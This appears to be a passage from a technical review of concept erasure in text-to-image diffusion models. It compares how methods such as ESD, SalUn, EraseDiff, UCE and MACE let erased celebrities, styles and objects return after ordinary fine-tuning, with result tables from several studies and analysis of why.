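Another recent method, from *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information* (2026), deliberately keeps the image prior and also does without a retain set. It trains the erased model toward the original model's overall distribution of pictures, which the paper identifies as the closest distribution to the original that doesn't depend on the concept's name. This keeps side effects low, but that distribution still contains churches, so the erased model is meant to ignore the word "church" while remaining able to draw one.

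### Ordinary fine-tuning can bring the concept back

People routinely fine-tune image generators on new pictures, so an erasure that lasts only until the next update has limited value. To test whether erasures last, George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Unlearning*, fine-tuned erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on ten related concepts, one after another, from most to least similar to the erased concept. For golf balls, the list ran from golf clubs to piano keyboards. Each concept had 50 generated pictures, and the researchers filtered out any that showed the erased concept.

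The table uses results from the supplement to *The Illusion of Unlearning*. A concept counted as revived when a classifier detected it in at least 30 percent of outputs and the CLIP score came within 0.02 of the original model's. The classifiers for golf balls and Van Gogh's style were vision transformers.

| Erased concept | Method | Recognized before fine-tuning | Recognized after ten concepts | Concepts needed for revival |
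|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golf ball | SalUn | 0% | 46% | 3 |
| Golf ball | ESD-u | 0% | 54% | 4 |
| Golf ball | UCE | 1% | 11% | Not revived |
| Golf ball | Receler | 0% | 4% | Not revived |
| Van Gogh | SalUn | 15% | 70% | 1 |
| Van Gogh | EraseDiff | 13% | 60% | 1 |
| Van Gogh | ESD-u | 8% | 44% | 5 |
| Van Gogh | Receler | 0% | 13% | Not revived |
| Brad Pitt | Selective Amnesia | 6% | 33% | Not revived |
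| Brad Pitt | ESD | 3% | 54% | 8 |

SalUn was no more stable than ESD-u on golf balls, and both SalUn and EraseDiff were less stable than ESD-u on Van Gogh. Selective Amnesia looks better, but partly because George and colleagues counted a concept as revived only if both its recognition rate and its CLIP score passed a threshold. Recognition of Angelina Jolie rose from 34 to 61 percent, but they recorded no revival because the CLIP score stayed too low. Recognition of nudity rose from 64 to 94 percent, almost the unedited model's 95 percent.

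Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, ran a larger comparison that included Scissorhands. They erased either 100 celebrities or three objects (automobiles, ships and birds), then fine-tuned on other randomly chosen concepts of the same kind. They scored the celebrities with the GIPHY detector and the objects with a CLIP classifier.

| Method | Celebrities, before | Celebrities, after | Objects, before | Objects, after |
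|---|---|---|---|---|
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| Scissorhands | 7.5% | 89.3% | 39.9% | 99.9% |
| SalUn | 36.3% | 93.9% | 83.1% | 91.3% |
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% | 19.2% | 99.0% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% | 4.5% | 3.3% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 3.0% |

(MACE is a text-keyed method that combines a direct edit to cross-attention with some fine-tuning.)

SalUn had hardly erased the objects, so its small rise there means little. EraseDiff had erased them almost perfectly but lost nearly all of that erasure. Very little training can undo an erasure. In a smaller test with ten celebrities, 20 fine-tuning steps brought some back after MACE had erased them.

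After fine-tuning, some models drew an erased object when the prompt named something else, such as an automobile in response to "airplane". This happened with ESD, UCE, MACE and the self-distillation method SDD, but apparently not with the image-trained methods SalUn, EraseDiff or Scissorhands.

Like fine-tuning, erasing a new concept can bring back concepts erased earlier. When *UnlearnCanvas* erased six styles in sequence, later erasures partly reactivated styles that the model had already unlearned.

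### What a quick return means

Fine-tuning on random celebrities can't teach a model what Jennifer Aniston looks like, so if her face comes back, the model must have retained that information. EraseDiff's rise from 0 to 69 percent on celebrities is therefore strong evidence that it left much of the information in place. The same is true of Scissorhands. The evidence is weaker for golf balls, because pictures of tees, driving ranges and other balls teach the model some of what a golf ball looks like.

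The overlap that makes erasure harm the model's other pictures can also make erasure easy to undo. A fine-tuning step on those other pictures moves the weights by $-\eta\,g_n$, which changes the loss on the forget set by about $-\eta\,g_f^\top g_n$. If $g_f^\top g_n$ is positive, the denoiser gets better at the erased concept without training on it.

Suriyakumar and colleagues go further and argue from a linear model that an erased concept will inevitably return to some extent whenever the new training overlaps with it. Their proof doesn't quite show that. It represents successful erasure as a denoiser that predicts no noise in the concept's directions, and shows that fine-tuning will change the weights for those directions. But such a denoiser leaves whatever it receives in those directions untouched, so if the erased concept were churches, a church in the input would remain. In the same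 linear model, training to convergence on pictures with no content in those directions would make the denoiser remove everything there as noise, which would change the weights without bringing the concept back.

If an erased concept returns quickly during fine-tuning, that doesn't show that the model could already draw it. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) uses fine-tuning to test whether the generative ability persists, but the concept could return quickly whether that ability was dormant or disconnected. *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, a study of internal representations, finds that many unlearning methods appear to work mainly because the features in a classifier's last layers no longer line up with its final decision. Fine-tuning may then only need to realign them. Something similar could happen in an image generator, though its parts are harder to separate.

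A slow return is even harder to interpret. ESD-u resisted learned embeddings and completion better than ESD-x. Yet in fine-tuning tests by Aladawi and colleagues, golf balls returned at the first checkpoint after ESD-u and the fourth after ESD-x. Van Gogh's style returned at the sixth after ESD-u and never after ESD-x. The researchers suggest that ordinary fine-tuning updates the same weights ESD-u changed, so it can directly reverse those changes.

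UCE hardly changes the image prior, and it completed the erased concept more often than any other method in the completion test. But its edit to the name survived fine-tuning almost intact, and only 0.4 percent of celebrity pictures were recognized afterward. Suriyakumar and colleagues think this is because the edit is confined to cross-attention and maps the name directly to something more general. A model can therefore retain nearly all its information about how a concept looks and still pass a fine-tuning test, as long as the test prompts use the concept's name.
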